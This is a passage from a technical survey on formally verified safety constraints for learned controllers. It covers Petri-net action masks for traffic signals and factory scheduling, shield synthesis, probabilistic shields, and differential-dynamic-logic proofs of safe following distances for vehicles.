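Rᵢ + Gᵢ + Yᵢ = 1 and Safe + Σ (Gᵢ + Yᵢ) = 1

so no pair can turn green while another is yellow. The net now has nine reachable markings (all red, four with one green and four with one yellow) out of 3⁴ = 81 settings. It still allows a yellow that lasts a thousandth of a second, because an ordinary Petri net fixes the order of events but not how long anything takes.

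### Time, data and priority

A timed Petri net adds delays to transitions. A seven-second delay on the change from green to yellow sets a seven-second minimum green. A maximum green requires a deadline by which the change must happen. If tokens stay where they are until a transition fires, delays and deadlines only remove runs that the untimed net allows, so the proof that two pairs are never green together still holds.

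Adding time makes the model larger. If each green lasts up to 30 seconds and is followed by 5 seconds of yellow and red, a model that counts whole seconds has 35 states for each of the four pairs, plus one in which all pairs are red and waiting, for a total of 141. To check that nobody waits longer than 120 seconds, the model must also track how long each pair has waited. Four counters from 0 to 120 have 121⁴, or about 214 million, combinations, many of which can never occur.

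Delays can also be random. Saleh and Chiachio model a system of five components that wear out after random times and take between half a day and ten days to repair. They estimate costs and failures by running the net many times, which is testing on a formal model rather than proof.

In a coloured Petri net, tokens carry data. The junction could have one Red place holding four tokens labelled 1 to 4, one Green place and one Safe place. Two transitions would then replace eight, and the net would have the same five markings. Sachweh and colleagues leave timed and coloured nets to future work, so their published net does not enforce a minimum green time.

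Some extensions to Petri nets make proofs harder. An inhibitor arc blocks a transition while a place holds a token, which could keep other pairs red while a fire engine approaches. Murata notes that such arcs make Petri nets as powerful as a general-purpose computer. No program can therefore decide, for every net with inhibitor arcs, whether it can reach a given marking. If the place that blocks the transition can hold only a limited number of tokens, an engineer can replace the inhibitor arc with an ordinary place called "no fire engine", which must hold a token before the other pairs can turn green.

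### Model checking and state explosion

Invariants suit requirements about sums that never change. For other requirements, an engineer can use model checking, in which a program examines every reachable state. The program starts from the initial marking, fires each possible transition and records any new markings, then does the same from each new marking until it finds no more. In the first junction net it finds five markings, and none of them has two green lights.

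To check "every red is followed by a green", the program looks for runs that break the requirement. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues explain how it builds an automaton that accepts exactly these runs, combines it with the model and searches for a loop that such a run could repeat for ever. In the junction net, it could report the loop "pair 1 turns green, pair 1 turns red", with pair 3 red throughout. The engineer can then decide whether to change the net or prove separately that the policy never follows this loop.

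Sachweh and colleagues name model checking as an advantage of their approach but report no results from it. With only five markings, model checking adds little to the proof by hand. It becomes more useful when several programs run at once and an engineer can no longer picture every possible order of events.

Wongpiromsarn and colleagues used the model checker Spin to check the emergency-stop logic of Alice, a self-driving car built at the California Institute of Technology. The logic had only five states, and the team wrote seven requirements for it, such as that a pause command eventually leads to the paused state. Spin found runs in which the state did not change as required. The driving software read the latest command only once, at the start of each cycle. If a pause command arrived during a cycle and a run command followed at once, the software never read the pause command and the car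 kept moving. The team changed the software to queue all commands and handle them one by one. A signal controller that reads its fire-engine detector only once per cycle could have the same fault.

The number of states limits this method. Ten independent junctions with five markings each have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 combined markings. Adding yellow places gives each junction nine markings, and the total rises to 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. This growth is called state explosion. An engineer can check independent junctions one at a time, but if a rule coordinates their greens, the engineer has to check them together.

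Model checkers can reduce the work by skipping runs that differ only in the order of unrelated events, or by storing large sets of states in compressed form. Lossy compression can make a new state indistinguishable from one already stored, so the checker skips it and may miss a violation. An assessor should therefore ask whether the developer used lossy compression.

Place invariants avoid the state-space explosion because computing them does not require listing the reachable markings. The model of the ten junctions has 90 places and 80 transitions, and linear algebra on its incidence matrix gives 50 independent invariants. But invariants cannot show that a queue is eventually served, and some true safety properties do not follow from them.

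Cronrath points out that a detailed simulation often has too many states to explore fully. A formal model avoids this by leaving out most of the physical detail.

### Computing the least restrictive supervisor

In supervisory control theory, an algorithm computes the constraint, whereas in the methods described so far the engineer designs it and then proves that it works. The engineer describes what the uncontrolled factory can do and what it should do, usually as two automata. The algorithm then produces a supervisor that watches events and blocks some of them.

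In this theory, the supervisor can block controllable events, such as starting a machine, but not uncontrollable ones, such as a machine finishing its work or breaking down. The algorithm combines the two automata and removes every state that breaks a requirement. It then removes states from which an uncontrollable event leads to a removed state, and states from which the system can no longer complete its task. It repeats this step until no such states remain.

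A supervisor that blocked every action would be safe but useless. Wonham, Cai and Rudie (2018), in *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems*, explain that when all events can be observed, there is a single best supervisor, called the least restrictive supervisor, which leaves the system as much freedom as the requirements allow. A learned policy can then choose among the remaining actions, so the constraint reduces its performance no more than necessary.

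Suppose the machine upstream of the parts buffer always delivers its part once it has started. If it starts while the buffer is full, the supervisor cannot stop it from finishing, and the downstream machine may not take a part in time. The least restrictive supervisor therefore blocks the start only when the buffer holds three parts.

The algorithm has to look several steps ahead, as the junction shows. Suppose the road authority decides that no pair may be passed over (another pair turns green instead) more than three times in a row. A filter that checks only the next action would allow pair 1 to turn green three times in succession. Each of the other pairs has then been passed over three times, and any further green would pass over at least two of them a fourth time. The filter therefore has to block every green, and the junction stays red for ever.

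The supervisor blocks even a second green in a row for pair 1, because the other pairs would then each have been passed over twice. Serving pair 2 next would bring pairs 3 and 4 to three, and serving either of them would then pass over the other a fourth time, which breaks the rule. With four pairs and a limit of three, the policy can choose any order in the first round but must repeat it afterwards. A higher limit would leave it more choice.

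The theory also has a timed version, in which events have delays and deadlines. The calculation is subject to state explosion too, and splitting the task between supervisors is risky because two that are each correct can block each other. When some events are hidden from the supervisor, there may be no single best answer.

In 2018, Wonham and colleagues knew of few realistic industrial applications of supervisory control. They mention the patient table of an MRI scanner, with over 6 billion states, and a canal lock in the Dutch city of Tilburg. They attribute the slow uptake partly to engineers' lack of experience with automata, but more to a lack of industrial-strength software. Cai's textbook *Invitation to Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems* (2024) comes with a Python tool, which should at least make the method easier to learn.

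### How a model goes wrong

Some modelling faults show up in routine checks, but others do not:

| Fault | Example | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Deadlock | A change to red does not return the Safe token | The search reaches a marking in which all pairs are red and nothing can fire |
| Missing arc | Pair 3 can turn green without taking the Safe token | The Safe sum is no longer constant, and a model checker finds pairs 1 and 3 green after two steps |
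| Missing capacity | The buffer has a Parts place but no Free place | The number of parts can grow without limit |
| Vacuous requirement | "Every button press leads to a walk signal", in a net where nobody can press the button | The requirement still holds if "walk signal" is replaced by something impossible |
| Event wrongly treated as controllable | The machine takes a Free token when it finishes, not when it starts | The model passes every check, but the real buffer can overflow |
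| Missing rule | The net has no pedestrians and no requirement mentions them | No check on the model reveals it |

The deadlocked junction would pass the test for conflicting greens, since at most one pair is ever green. An assessor should therefore ask for evidence both that the system avoids harm and that it can do its job. One simple check is to use the tool to search for a run in which every pair turns green and then red again.

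Vacuous requirements often arise from assumptions, and they are easy to overlook because the tool reports success. For example, a developer might prove that every queue is served if the policy never waits for ever, but use a timed net whose minimum green is longer than its maximum. If no run gets past the first green, the assumption never holds and the proof gives no information about whether queues are served. The developer should show at least one run that satisfies the assumption.

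In the buffer example, the machine in the faulty model cannot finish when no slot is free, but a real machine may finish anyway. To find such mistakes, someone who knows the equipment has to check, for each transition, whether the controller can prevent that event.

A person also has to check for missing rules. The junction with yellow lights has only nine markings, so a signal engineer can compare them all with the signal plan and notice that the net has no walk signal. In a larger net, the engineer can instead compare the transitions and their arcs with the written rules and records of past faults.

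## Holding the learner to the model in training and in service

A Petri net of the junction affects a learned controller only once engineers connect the two. They can penalise the controller in training whenever it chooses an action that the net forbids, or replace a forbidden action before it reaches the lights. They can also use an action mask to remove forbidden actions before the controller chooses.

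Replacement and masking can guarantee that no forbidden action reaches the lights, if they stay active in service as well as in training. A penalty cannot guarantee this, because it only influences what the network learns.

### Why penalties are not enough

Suppose that turning pair 2 green while pair 1 is still green shortens the queues enough to add 8 to the return, and the penalty for doing so is 5. The policy with the highest return then breaks the rule. With a penalty of 500, the best policy obeys the rule, but a trained network only approximates that policy. The network also has to try forbidden actions during training to learn their penalties, as Stappert, Lutz and colleagues (2025) point out in *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research*.

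In *Confessions of a Masked MDP*, Reboul, Croissant and Halconruy (2026) call penalties "fundamentally flawed" as a way to learn which actions are permitted. A single attempt can settle whether an action is permitted, but a penalty mixes that clear answer into a noisy reward, which the learner has to average over many attempts.

Experiments support this. *Policy-Based Reinforcement Learning with Action Masking for Dynamic Job Shop Scheduling* (Lassoued, Lier and Schwung, 2026) summarises an earlier comparison by Huang and Ontañón, in which penalties needed careful tuning and became much less effective as the number of actions grew. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) cites experiments in which changing the reward could not ensure safety when several learners acted at once.

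### Masking the choice and the update

For a network that outputs one Q value per action, a mask restricts the choice to the permitted action with the highest value. Many other methods train a network that gives each action a score z and converts the scores into probabilities:

probability of a = exp(z(a)) / Σ exp(z(a′))

where the sum runs over all actions a′. The mask sets the score of a forbidden action to minus infinity, so its probability becomes zero and the other probabilities grow in proportion. In an example from Stappert and colleagues, three actions with equal scores each have a probability of one third. When the mask removes one of them, the other two have a probability of one half each.

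In Q-learning the mask also has to enter the update. Sachweh and colleagues let the maximum run only over permitted actions:

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · (r + γ · max { Q(s′, a′) : a′ permitted in s′ })

The state s now combines the traffic data with the marking of the Petri net. The permitted actions are the transitions that can fire in that marking, plus doing nothing.

Suppose pair 1 is green in the next state, and the network gives "turn pair 2 green" a value of 8, "do nothing" 6 and "turn pair 1 red" 5. The net forbids turning pair 2 green, so the masked update uses the 6. With r = 1, γ = 0.9, α = 0.1 and an old value of 5, it gives 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 × 6) = 5.14. An unmasked update would use the 8 and give 5.32, basing the current action's value on a next action that the mask rules out. The controller never carries out that action, so experience would not correct the 8.

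Every change to the lights is now a transition that the net allows, so the earlier proof that two pairs are never green together applies.

### What the masked controller achieved at the junction

Sachweh and colleagues compared an ordinary deep Q-network with a masked one in simulation. They trained 256 networks of each kind, each with a different reward setting, for 15 million steps per network. They then ran the two best networks of each kind, and two fixed signal cycles, 200 times, with each run lasting at most 1,000 time steps.

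| Controller | Average wait (time steps) | Forbidden actions proposed | Average length of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmasked network, best | 7.24 | 35% | 999.9 |
| Unmasked network, second | 7.56 | 39% | 994.5 |
| Masked network, best | 6.56 | 0% | 1,000 |
| Masked network, second | 6.89 | 0% | 1,000 |
| Fixed cycle, shorter wait | 17.2 | 0% | 133 |
| Fixed cycle, longer wait | 24.5 | 0% | 395 |

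The zeros for the masked networks follow from the design, so they confirm only that the program worked as intended. The shorter waits are the more informative result, but the evidence for them is weak. The best masked network cut the average wait by 9.5% compared with the best unmasked one. However, Sachweh and colleagues trained only one network per setting and reported the best of 256, and networks trained with identical settings can differ widely by chance. Repeating the experiment with new random seeds could shrink the gap or reverse it.

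The experiment does not compare masking with penalties. The reward formula had an optional bonus for permitted actions, but neither of the two unmasked networks used it. The filter described earlier also kept their forbidden choices from reaching the lights.

That filter may explain much of the 35%. While pair 1 is green, the net permits only two of the nine actions, and the filter turned the other seven into "do nothing". So even where holding the green was best, a forbidden action could easily have the highest value.

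The fixed cycles are easy to beat. In the one with the shorter wait, each green lasts a single time step and all the lights are red half of the time, whereas the learned controllers can adjust the length of each green to the queue. Sachweh and colleagues say that variations on the two cycles did worse. But the waits in the table cover periods of different lengths, which matters because the junction starts empty and fills slowly. Runs lasted 133 steps on average under the cycle with the shorter wait and 395 under the other.

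### An action that looks safe for one more step

The mask at the junction checks only whether a transition can fire now, which is enough because the net's structure rules out conflicting green lights. In other systems, an action can be harmless in the next step but make a later violation unavoidable.

In one version of the parts buffer example, the buffer holds up to three parts, and each part the upstream machine releases arrives by conveyor one step later. In each step the downstream machine removes one part or, if it is busy, none. The controller can release a part or hold it back. The state consists of the number of parts in the buffer and the number in transit, which is 0 or 1.

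A mask that checks only one step ahead can permit an action that makes a later overflow unavoidable. If the buffer holds three parts and none are in transit, the mask permits releasing another, because the buffer will still hold at most three in the next step. But the buffer may then be full with a part on its way, and if the downstream machine is still busy, the buffer overflows whatever the controller does.

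To find all such states, an engineer works backwards from the violation:

1. Start with the states in which the buffer has overflowed.
2. Add every state in which each available action could lead to a state already in the set, if the downstream machine behaves as badly as possible.
3. Repeat the second step until it adds nothing.

The result is the losing set, the states from which the controller can no longer rule out an overflow. The table shows the worst next state for the four states that matter, written as parts in the buffer plus parts in transit:

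| State | If the controller holds | If the controller releases |
|---|---|---|
| 2 + 0 | 2 + 0 | 2 + 1 |
| 2 + 1 | 3 + 0 | 3 + 1 |
| 3 + 0 | 3 + 0 | 3 + 1 |
| 3 + 1 | overflow | overflow |

The first pass adds 3 + 1, since both actions can lead to an overflow. The second pass adds nothing, because holding is still safe in 2 + 1 and 3 + 0. The losing set is therefore 3 + 1 and the overflow.

The controller must never take an action that could lead into this set. Releasing a part leads to 3 + 1 in the worst case exactly when the buffer and the conveyor together hold three parts. The shield therefore needs only one rule, which permits a release only if they together hold at most two parts. Only a release can raise this total, so it never exceeds three. Holding is always permitted, so the controller always has an available action.

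If the Petri net consumes the machine's Free token on release rather than on delivery, it already contains this rule, and a one-step mask on it is enough. If the conveyor takes two steps, the backward calculation needs one more pass but gives the same rule, whereas a check that looks two steps ahead would fail again.

### Shield synthesis as a game

For larger systems, a program has to do this calculation. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues gave an algorithm for it in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017). The engineer supplies a requirement in temporal logic and an abstract model of the controller's surroundings, and the algorithm produces the shield. In an example from *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the requirement is □ ¬collide (never collide). If an action would lead to a collision, the shield can replace it with "turn right".

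The calculation treats the situation as a game between the controller and its environment. In each round the controller picks an action, and then the environment picks one of the outcomes that the model allows. The environment wins if the requirement ever fails; otherwise the controller wins. Treating a downstream machine as an opponent, though it isn't really one, ensures that the result holds for everything the machine might do.

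In a game of this kind with finitely many states, every state is winning for exactly one of the two players. The backward calculation finds the states that are winning for the environment, which form the losing set. In every other state, the controller has at least one action whose outcomes all stay outside the losing set. Like the least restrictive supervisor, the shield permits all such actions and blocks the rest.

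Engineers can place the shield before the policy, where it masks forbidden actions, or after it, where it replaces any forbidden action the policy chooses. In both places the shield uses only the observed state, the model and the requirement, not information about the network. The proof therefore still holds after retraining, unlike earlier test results.

Alshiekh and colleagues found that their shielded learners did at least as well as unshielded ones in every experiment and usually learned better. They see the main drawback as the need for an approximate model of which actions are unsafe and when. Sachweh and colleagues similarly object that engineers must know the dangerous states in advance and build the shield by hand. They propose reusing a company's existing Petri net, but this does not remove that work, because the net may leave out the dangerous states.

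State explosion limits shields as it limits model checking. A program can compute the whole table of permitted actions in advance, which takes time and memory, or work out the permitted actions while the system runs, in time for each decision. *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* proposes a method of the second type for several learners at once. The following car's speed and distance vary continuously, so no table can list all the states, and the losing set has to be derived from the equations of motion.

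### Shields that accept some risk

A shield that assumes the worst can block many harmless actions. If the downstream machine removes a part in nine steps out of ten, most releases into a full buffer would do no harm. A probabilistic shield uses such figures to estimate how likely each action is to lead to a violation within a certain number of steps, and blocks the action only if the risk is too high. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (2020) traces the term to a paper by Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues from the same year.

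In the state 3 + 0, a release causes an overflow only if the downstream machine removes nothing in either of the next two steps. If the steps are independent, the probability of an overflow is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%. A shield with a limit of 2% would permit the release, and one with a limit of 0.5% would block it. If every action in a state exceeds the limit, as may happen in some systems, the shield must still permit the least risky one.

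The limit applies to each decision, so the risk accumulates over repeated decisions. After 100 such releases, the chance of at least one overflow is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An assessor with an annual target therefore needs to know how often the controller's decisions carry a risk close to the limit.

The 1% figure also assumes that removals at different steps are independent. If the downstream machine usually stops because of a jam that lasts several minutes, one step without a removal makes a second very likely, and the risk of a release is closer to 10% than to 1%. The game doesn't require these probabilities, since it assumes only that the machine might remove nothing. A probabilistic shield is better suited to preventing an overflow that loses a few parts than to preventing conflicting green signals.

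### Shields for learned traffic lights

Avni and colleagues tested shields on learned traffic-light controllers in *Run-Time Optimization for Learned Controllers through Quantitative Games* (2019). These shields enforce a measure of performance, such as short queues, instead of a rule that is either kept or broken.

A shield of this type also needs a model of the traffic, and the model can become wrong. *Adaptive Shielding under Uncertainty* (2020) estimates the model's probabilities from what happens during operation. In its traffic case study, an accident on a highway sent many more cars onto smaller roads. This caused a traffic jam with the unshielded controller, but traffic kept moving through the city with the adaptive shield.

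That result concerns congestion, not collisions. It suggests that a shield can help a learned controller in conditions unlike those in its training, where such controllers are weakest. But when a shield updates its own model, any guarantee holds only for the current estimates, which lag behind sudden changes. A road authority could use an adaptive shield to manage queues and a fixed one to prevent conflicting green lights, because traffic conditions do not affect which greens conflict.

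### Petri-net masks in factory scheduling

Two 2026 studies with the same first author use Petri nets to schedule work in simulated factories. In both, the nets' tokens carry data and their transitions take time. The learned controller chooses which job to start next, and the net masks out jobs that cannot start.

In the job-shop study, Lassoued and colleagues simulated machines that break down at random. They ran each case 100 times and exposed every method to the same breakdowns. On 20 small cases, with up to ten jobs and five machines, the learned controller needed 84.8 time steps on average to finish all the work. Twelve simple dispatching rules, such as "shortest job first", averaged 87.5, which is 3% more. A planner who knew the best rule for each case in advance would have needed 85.5, less than 1% more than the learned controller.

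On large cases, with up to 100 jobs and 20 machines, the learned controller beat the average rule by about 1%. For 50 jobs on 15 machines, the controller took 3,627 steps, while the rule that picks the job with the shortest next operation took 3,575. That rule also beat the controller with 100 jobs on 20 machines. All the rules used the same mask, so these figures measure what learning adds to a masked system, which is very little for a factory that already has a good rule.

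In the other study, *Flexible Manufacturing Systems Intralogistics*, Lassoued, Baheti and colleagues (2026) add driverless vehicles that carry the workpieces and, in the harder cases, tools that the machines share. The main competing method is symbiotic organisms search, which improves a set of candidate schedules step by step.

| Case | Learned controller: production time | Search: production time | Learned controller: computing time | Search: computing time |
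|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten small cases, vehicles only (average) | 101.9 | 96.6 | 0.24 s | 217 s |
| 15 jobs, 15 machines, vehicles only | 1,801 | 2,194 | 5.5 s | 600 s |
| 15 jobs, 15 machines, vehicles and tools | 2,639 | 4,057 | 14.5 s | 600 s |
| 100 jobs, 20 machines, vehicles and tools | 18,845 | 30,537 | 144 s | 600 s |

The search found better schedules on the small cases. It did poorly on the large ones largely because it was limited to ten minutes, whereas a full search with 15 jobs and 15 machines took 31 hours. The comparison is fair for a factory that must reschedule within minutes of a change, but it does not show that the learned schedules are close to the best possible.

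Both studies also trained a controller without the mask, and in both its reward fluctuated and ended lower. With the mask, the reward in the vehicle study rose steadily and settled after about 200,000 steps. The mask also let a single network in that study schedule factories of different sizes. A network has a fixed number of outputs, but the mask can switch off those for jobs that do not exist. That network's schedules were about 4% longer on average than those of networks trained for each size.

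Most forbidden actions in these studies are impossible ones, such as starting a job that has no operations left. Without the mask, the simulation could ignore such a choice and carry on. The results are therefore evidence that masks make learning more efficient, but they don't show whether masks prevent accidents.

### Dependence on the mask

A masked network does not learn the rule that the mask enforces. In the Q-learning example, "turn pair 2 green" had the highest value, 8, and the masked update never uses or corrects that value. If the mask failed in service, the controller would choose this action. The mask is therefore part of the safety function, and its software has to meet the corresponding target. The installation also needs a safe response for when the mask fails, such as flashing red at a junction.

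Lassoued and colleagues object to this dependence in the job-shop study and propose a variant that teaches the network the rule. It adds a term to the quantity that training minimises:

λ · Σ π(a | s), summed over all forbidden actions a

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the network assigns to action a in state s, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. During training, the penalty pushes the probability of forbidden actions towards zero, and Lassoued and colleagues expect the external mask to become less necessary over time.

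They report no separate results for this variant. Without the mask, it discourages forbidden actions, as any penalty does, but does not guarantee that the controller avoids them. Suppose training reduces the total probability of forbidden actions to 0.1% per decision. A schedule with 100 jobs of 20 operations each takes 2,000 decisions, so a controller that draws its actions at random from these probabilities would still choose about two forbidden ones. The penalty could still be worth adding to the mask, because a network that has learned the rule would do less harm if the mask failed.

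### Lost performance and misplaced credit

A mask cannot improve the best possible policy, since it only removes actions. Masked networks can still perform better in practice, because training rarely finds the best policy and having fewer actions to choose from makes the search easier. Whether masking helps overall depends on which actions it removes.

Stappert and colleagues studied masks based on human rules of thumb. One type permits only actions within a distance M of what the rule suggests. If the rule suggests ordering 50 items and M is 10, the policy can order only 40 to 60, so it cannot learn to order 80 even when that is the best order.

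They found that masks based on such rules led to considerably better policies in a car factory's paint shop, where the aim is to change colour as rarely as possible. In a second problem, the controller had to limit peak power demand but could switch equipment off only a limited number of times, and it never learned to do this well without a mask. However, overly restrictive masks reduced performance. An assessor should therefore ask which parts of a mask enforce safety and which express a preference, because the developer can relax a preference without affecting the proof.

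Stappert and colleagues describe two ways to combine a safety mask with a preference mask. The first permits only actions that both masks permit, which may leave no action at all. The second gives one mask priority and applies the other only in states where the priority mask forbids nothing. If the developer gives priority to the preference mask, the safety mask has no effect in any state where the preference mask forbids an action.

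Replacing an action after the network has chosen it creates a different problem, because the reward then comes from an action the network did not choose. Suppose the network proposes turning pair 2 green, the shield substitutes "do nothing", and the step earns a reward of 1. If the training program credits the proposed action, the network learns to treat the forbidden action as harmless, as may have happened at the junction. If the program credits "do nothing", the network's estimate for that action becomes accurate, but it learns nothing about its proposal and may repeat it. The program can also record both actions and penalize the proposed one. A mask avoids the problem because the chosen action is always carried out.

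Lassoued and colleagues note that a controller can also get stuck if the simulation ignores a forbidden action, because the state stays the same and a deterministic policy makes the same choice again, possibly forever. In their test without a mask, they therefore replaced forbidden actions with random permitted ones. This keeps a simulated factory running, but few road authorities would accept random changes to traffic signals.

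### Starvation

Masks and shields for safety properties do not prevent starvation, in which the policy keeps one signal green forever while other queues wait. The reward may discourage starvation but, like a penalty, cannot rule it out.

The simplest remedy is a deadline, which a shield can enforce if it acts early enough. Suppose no pair with a queue may wait more than 120 seconds, each green lasts at least 7 seconds, and a 5-second clearance of yellow and red follows each green. Pair 1 is green, and the other three pairs began to wait at the same moment. Ending the green 115 seconds into their wait would serve pair 2 just in time, but pairs 3 and 4 would miss the deadline. Pair 4, served last, must wait through pair 1's clearance and then at least 12 seconds each for pairs 2 and 3, a total of 29 seconds. The shield must therefore end pair 1's green no later than 91 seconds into the wait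 and then permit only the shortest greens.

Such a rule guarantees that a green begins in time, but not that 7 seconds are enough to clear the queue. If the deadline is too short for the traffic, the shield will make most of the decisions instead of the learned policy.

A shield can also enforce liveness directly. *Follow the STARs* (2025) extends shielding to ω-regular requirements, which include liveness properties such as "every queue is served again and again" as well as safety properties. For a junction, a deadline is usually better, because drivers need a green within minutes.

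### When nobody can write the mask in advance

In some applications it is hard to find out which actions are permitted. Reboul and colleagues give the example of civil engineering, where each action changes a design and only an extensive simulation can show whether the new design meets the rules. They study learners that discover the mask by trying actions. In their setting, each attempt reveals exactly how far the action lies inside or outside the permitted range, and a weighted sum of d known features determines that distance. A learner then makes at most d mistakes if it never takes an action it could have known to be forbidden.

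That is a strong result for simulated designs, where a mistake wastes only computing time. At a live junction with 20 features, however, the learner could make up to 20 forbidden signal changes. It would have to make those mistakes in a simulator instead, and the mask would then be only as accurate as the simulator.

*Neuro-symbolic Action Masking for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Han, Dastani and Wang, 2026) considers cases where engineers know the rules but the controller cannot directly observe the facts they apply to. In one test, the controller sees a picture of a Sudoku puzzle and must fill in the numbers. A second network learns to read the picture, and its structure excludes any reading that contradicts the rules, such as one with two numbers in one square. The most probable reading then determines which actions the mask blocks.

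This substantially reduced violations during training but did not eliminate them, because a mask derived from a wrong reading can permit a forbidden move. Similarly, when a signal controller relies on a camera, a rule that forbids a green light while someone is on the crossing is only as reliable as the program that detects the person.

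## Proving safety for vehicles and other continuous motion

The rules for the junction and the parts buffer use whole units, but the gap between two cars can take any value and keeps changing between decisions. An engineer could divide gaps and speeds into a grid and treat each cell as a state. But a cell labelled "11 metres" covers gaps from 10.5 to 11.5 metres, and accelerating may be safe at one end and unsafe at the other, so a safe mask has to be based on the worst gap in the cell. Smaller cells leave less unnecessary distance between cars, but the number of states grows quickly. With steps of one centimetre and one centimetre per second, gaps up to 100 metres and speeds up to 50 metres per second give 50 million states for a single pair of cars.

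A hybrid model combines discrete decisions with differential equations, which give the rate at which each quantity changes, so it needs no grid. *Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning* (2017) describes a car by its position, speed and deceleration, together with two modes. In cruise mode the speed stays constant, and in brake mode it falls according to a braking profile. A compressed-air supply with three compressors can be modelled the same way. It has eight modes, one for each combination of running compressors, and the pressure rises or falls at a different rate in each.

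### The gap that a following car needs

Let v be the closing speed, which is how much faster the following car travels than the car in front. The following car can always brake at rate B, can accelerate at up to rate A, and makes a new decision every T seconds. For now, the car in front keeps a constant speed. These values determine how large the gap must be for the following car to accelerate safely for one more interval.

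In the worst case it accelerates at A for the whole interval and then brakes at B until the two speeds match. The gap has to cover three distances:

- Braking from the present closing speed takes v/B seconds at an average closing speed of v/2, which uses up v²/(2B).
- During the interval itself, the gap shrinks by Tv at the present closing speed and by a further AT²/2 because of the acceleration.
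- The closing speed has meanwhile grown to v + AT, so braking uses up (v + AT)²/(2B) instead of v²/(2B). The difference is (A/B)(AT²/2 + Tv).

Added together, they give the condition

gap ≥ v²/(2B) + (A/B + 1)(AT²/2 + Tv)

For v = 10 m/s, B = 5 m/s², A = 2 m/s² and T = 0.1 s, the three distances are 10, 1.01 and 0.40 metres, so the car needs a gap of 11.4 metres.

If the controller could react instantly, only the first distance would remain. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (2022) therefore uses two thresholds. The ordinary decision logic must keep the safe distance for a full interval, while the emergency controller relies on the shorter distance for an interval of zero. In the example, the two differ by 1.4 metres. If the controller decided only once a second, the required gap would be 25.4 metres, so a faster computer can let the controller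 keep a smaller gap without reducing safety.

The condition also becomes less strict if the controller tests the acceleration it is about to apply instead of the highest possible one. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) proves this version for robots, which then need emergency braking only when no other choice is safe. In the example, accelerating at 0.5 m/s² requires a gap of 11.1 metres, so the car may still do so at 11.2 metres. A test based on the highest acceleration would make it brake at that distance.

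Other situations add terms. In *Collaborative Verification-Driven Engineering of Hybrid Systems* (2014), a robot must leave room for an obstacle to keep approaching until the robot has stopped. With the numbers above, the interval and the braking together take 2.14 seconds, so an obstacle approaching at 1 m/s adds 2.14 metres.

### From the formula to a machine-checked proof

Differential dynamic logic is a notation for proving statements about hybrid models, and KeYmaera X is a program that checks such proofs. A typical statement has the form

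start → [(control; motion)*] safe

Here "control" stands for the permitted decisions and "motion" for the differential equations, which run for at most T seconds at a time. The star means that the pair repeats any number of times, so the proof covers a journey of any length. The square brackets mean that "safe" holds in every state the repetition can reach, whichever permitted decisions the controller makes.

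It relies on an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and survives each round. For the following car the invariant is

gap ≥ v²/(2B)

which means that full braking can still prevent a collision. Every state in which the closing car violates it belongs to the losing set. Full braking preserves the invariant, because the gap and the remaining braking distance shrink by exactly the same amount. Acceleration preserves it when the gap passes the test derived above.

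When a controller brakes partially, a test that checks only the final gap can miss a collision. Suppose the gap is 12 centimetres, the closing speed is 1 m/s, and the controller brakes at 4 m/s² for half a second. At the end, the calculated gap is 12 centimetres again and the cars are moving apart, so the test passes. But the closing speed takes a quarter of a second to reach zero, and in that time the car closes 12.5 centimetres, so the cars collide. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) includes an extra condition for this case. A person can easily overlook it, which is a good reason to let a program check the proof.

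### When the car in front brakes

The weakest assumption so far is that the car in front keeps a constant speed. If both cars travel at 30 m/s, the closing speed is zero and the formula gives a minimum gap of 1.4 centimetres. That is correct within the model but far too small on a motorway, where the car in front may brake.

The cruise-control model in *Practical Verification of Decision-Making in Agent-Based Autonomous Systems* (2013) lets the car in front have any acceleration within its range, so the proof has to compare where the two cars would stop. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) assumes that the car in front brakes as hard as it can, while the following car achieves only its guaranteed minimum braking. Even if the following car is braking harder than that minimum, the proof does not assume it will continue to.

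Suppose two cars are travelling at 30 m/s. The front car can brake at 8 m/s², but the following car can be relied on to brake at only 5 m/s². The front car stops in 56 metres. The following car, after accelerating at 2 m/s² for a tenth of a second, needs 94 metres, so it must keep a gap of 38 metres. If both cars were certain to brake at 8 m/s², 3.8 metres would be enough. Uncertainty about the brakes therefore accounts for most of the gap, and the controller's delay for only a small part.

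Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal driving rules proposed by the driver-assistance company Mobileye, uses the same comparison. In the version in *Vision Zero* (2019), the rear car increases its braking force gradually when the gap becomes too small. The safe distance is the distance the rear car covers during that build-up, plus its remaining stopping distance, minus the front car's stopping distance. An inductive proof shows that a car that starts at a safe distance and follows the rule never hits the car in front, as long as the car in front brakes no harder than a stated maximum.

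The guarantee assumes that other vehicles never slow down faster than a chosen maximum. It no longer holds if a lorry hits a stationary obstacle and stops far more abruptly than its brakes could manage. An assessor should ask which maximum the developer chose and why, because a low figure allows short gaps and smooth traffic but means the proof covers fewer situations.

### Learning among the proved actions

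A proof of this kind shows that a set of actions is safe, but not which of them is best. In Fulton and Platzer's method, Justified Speculative Control, a learned policy chooses among them. KeYmaera X translates the proved model into two arithmetic tests, each with its own proof of correctness.

The controller monitor tests an action before the car carries it out. In the car-following model, braking always passes, acceleration passes if the gap satisfies the formula, and holding the relative speed passes only if that speed is zero. The learner can choose any action that passes, much as it would with an action mask.

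After each step, the model monitor checks whether the motion matched the model's equations. If the gap was 20 metres, the closing speed 10 m/s and the acceleration 2 m/s², then a tenth of a second later the closing speed should be 10.2 m/s and the gap 18.99 metres. If the sensors measure something else, the equations did not describe the actual motion. The proof then no longer applies, and the method lets the learner try any action, including those not proved safe.

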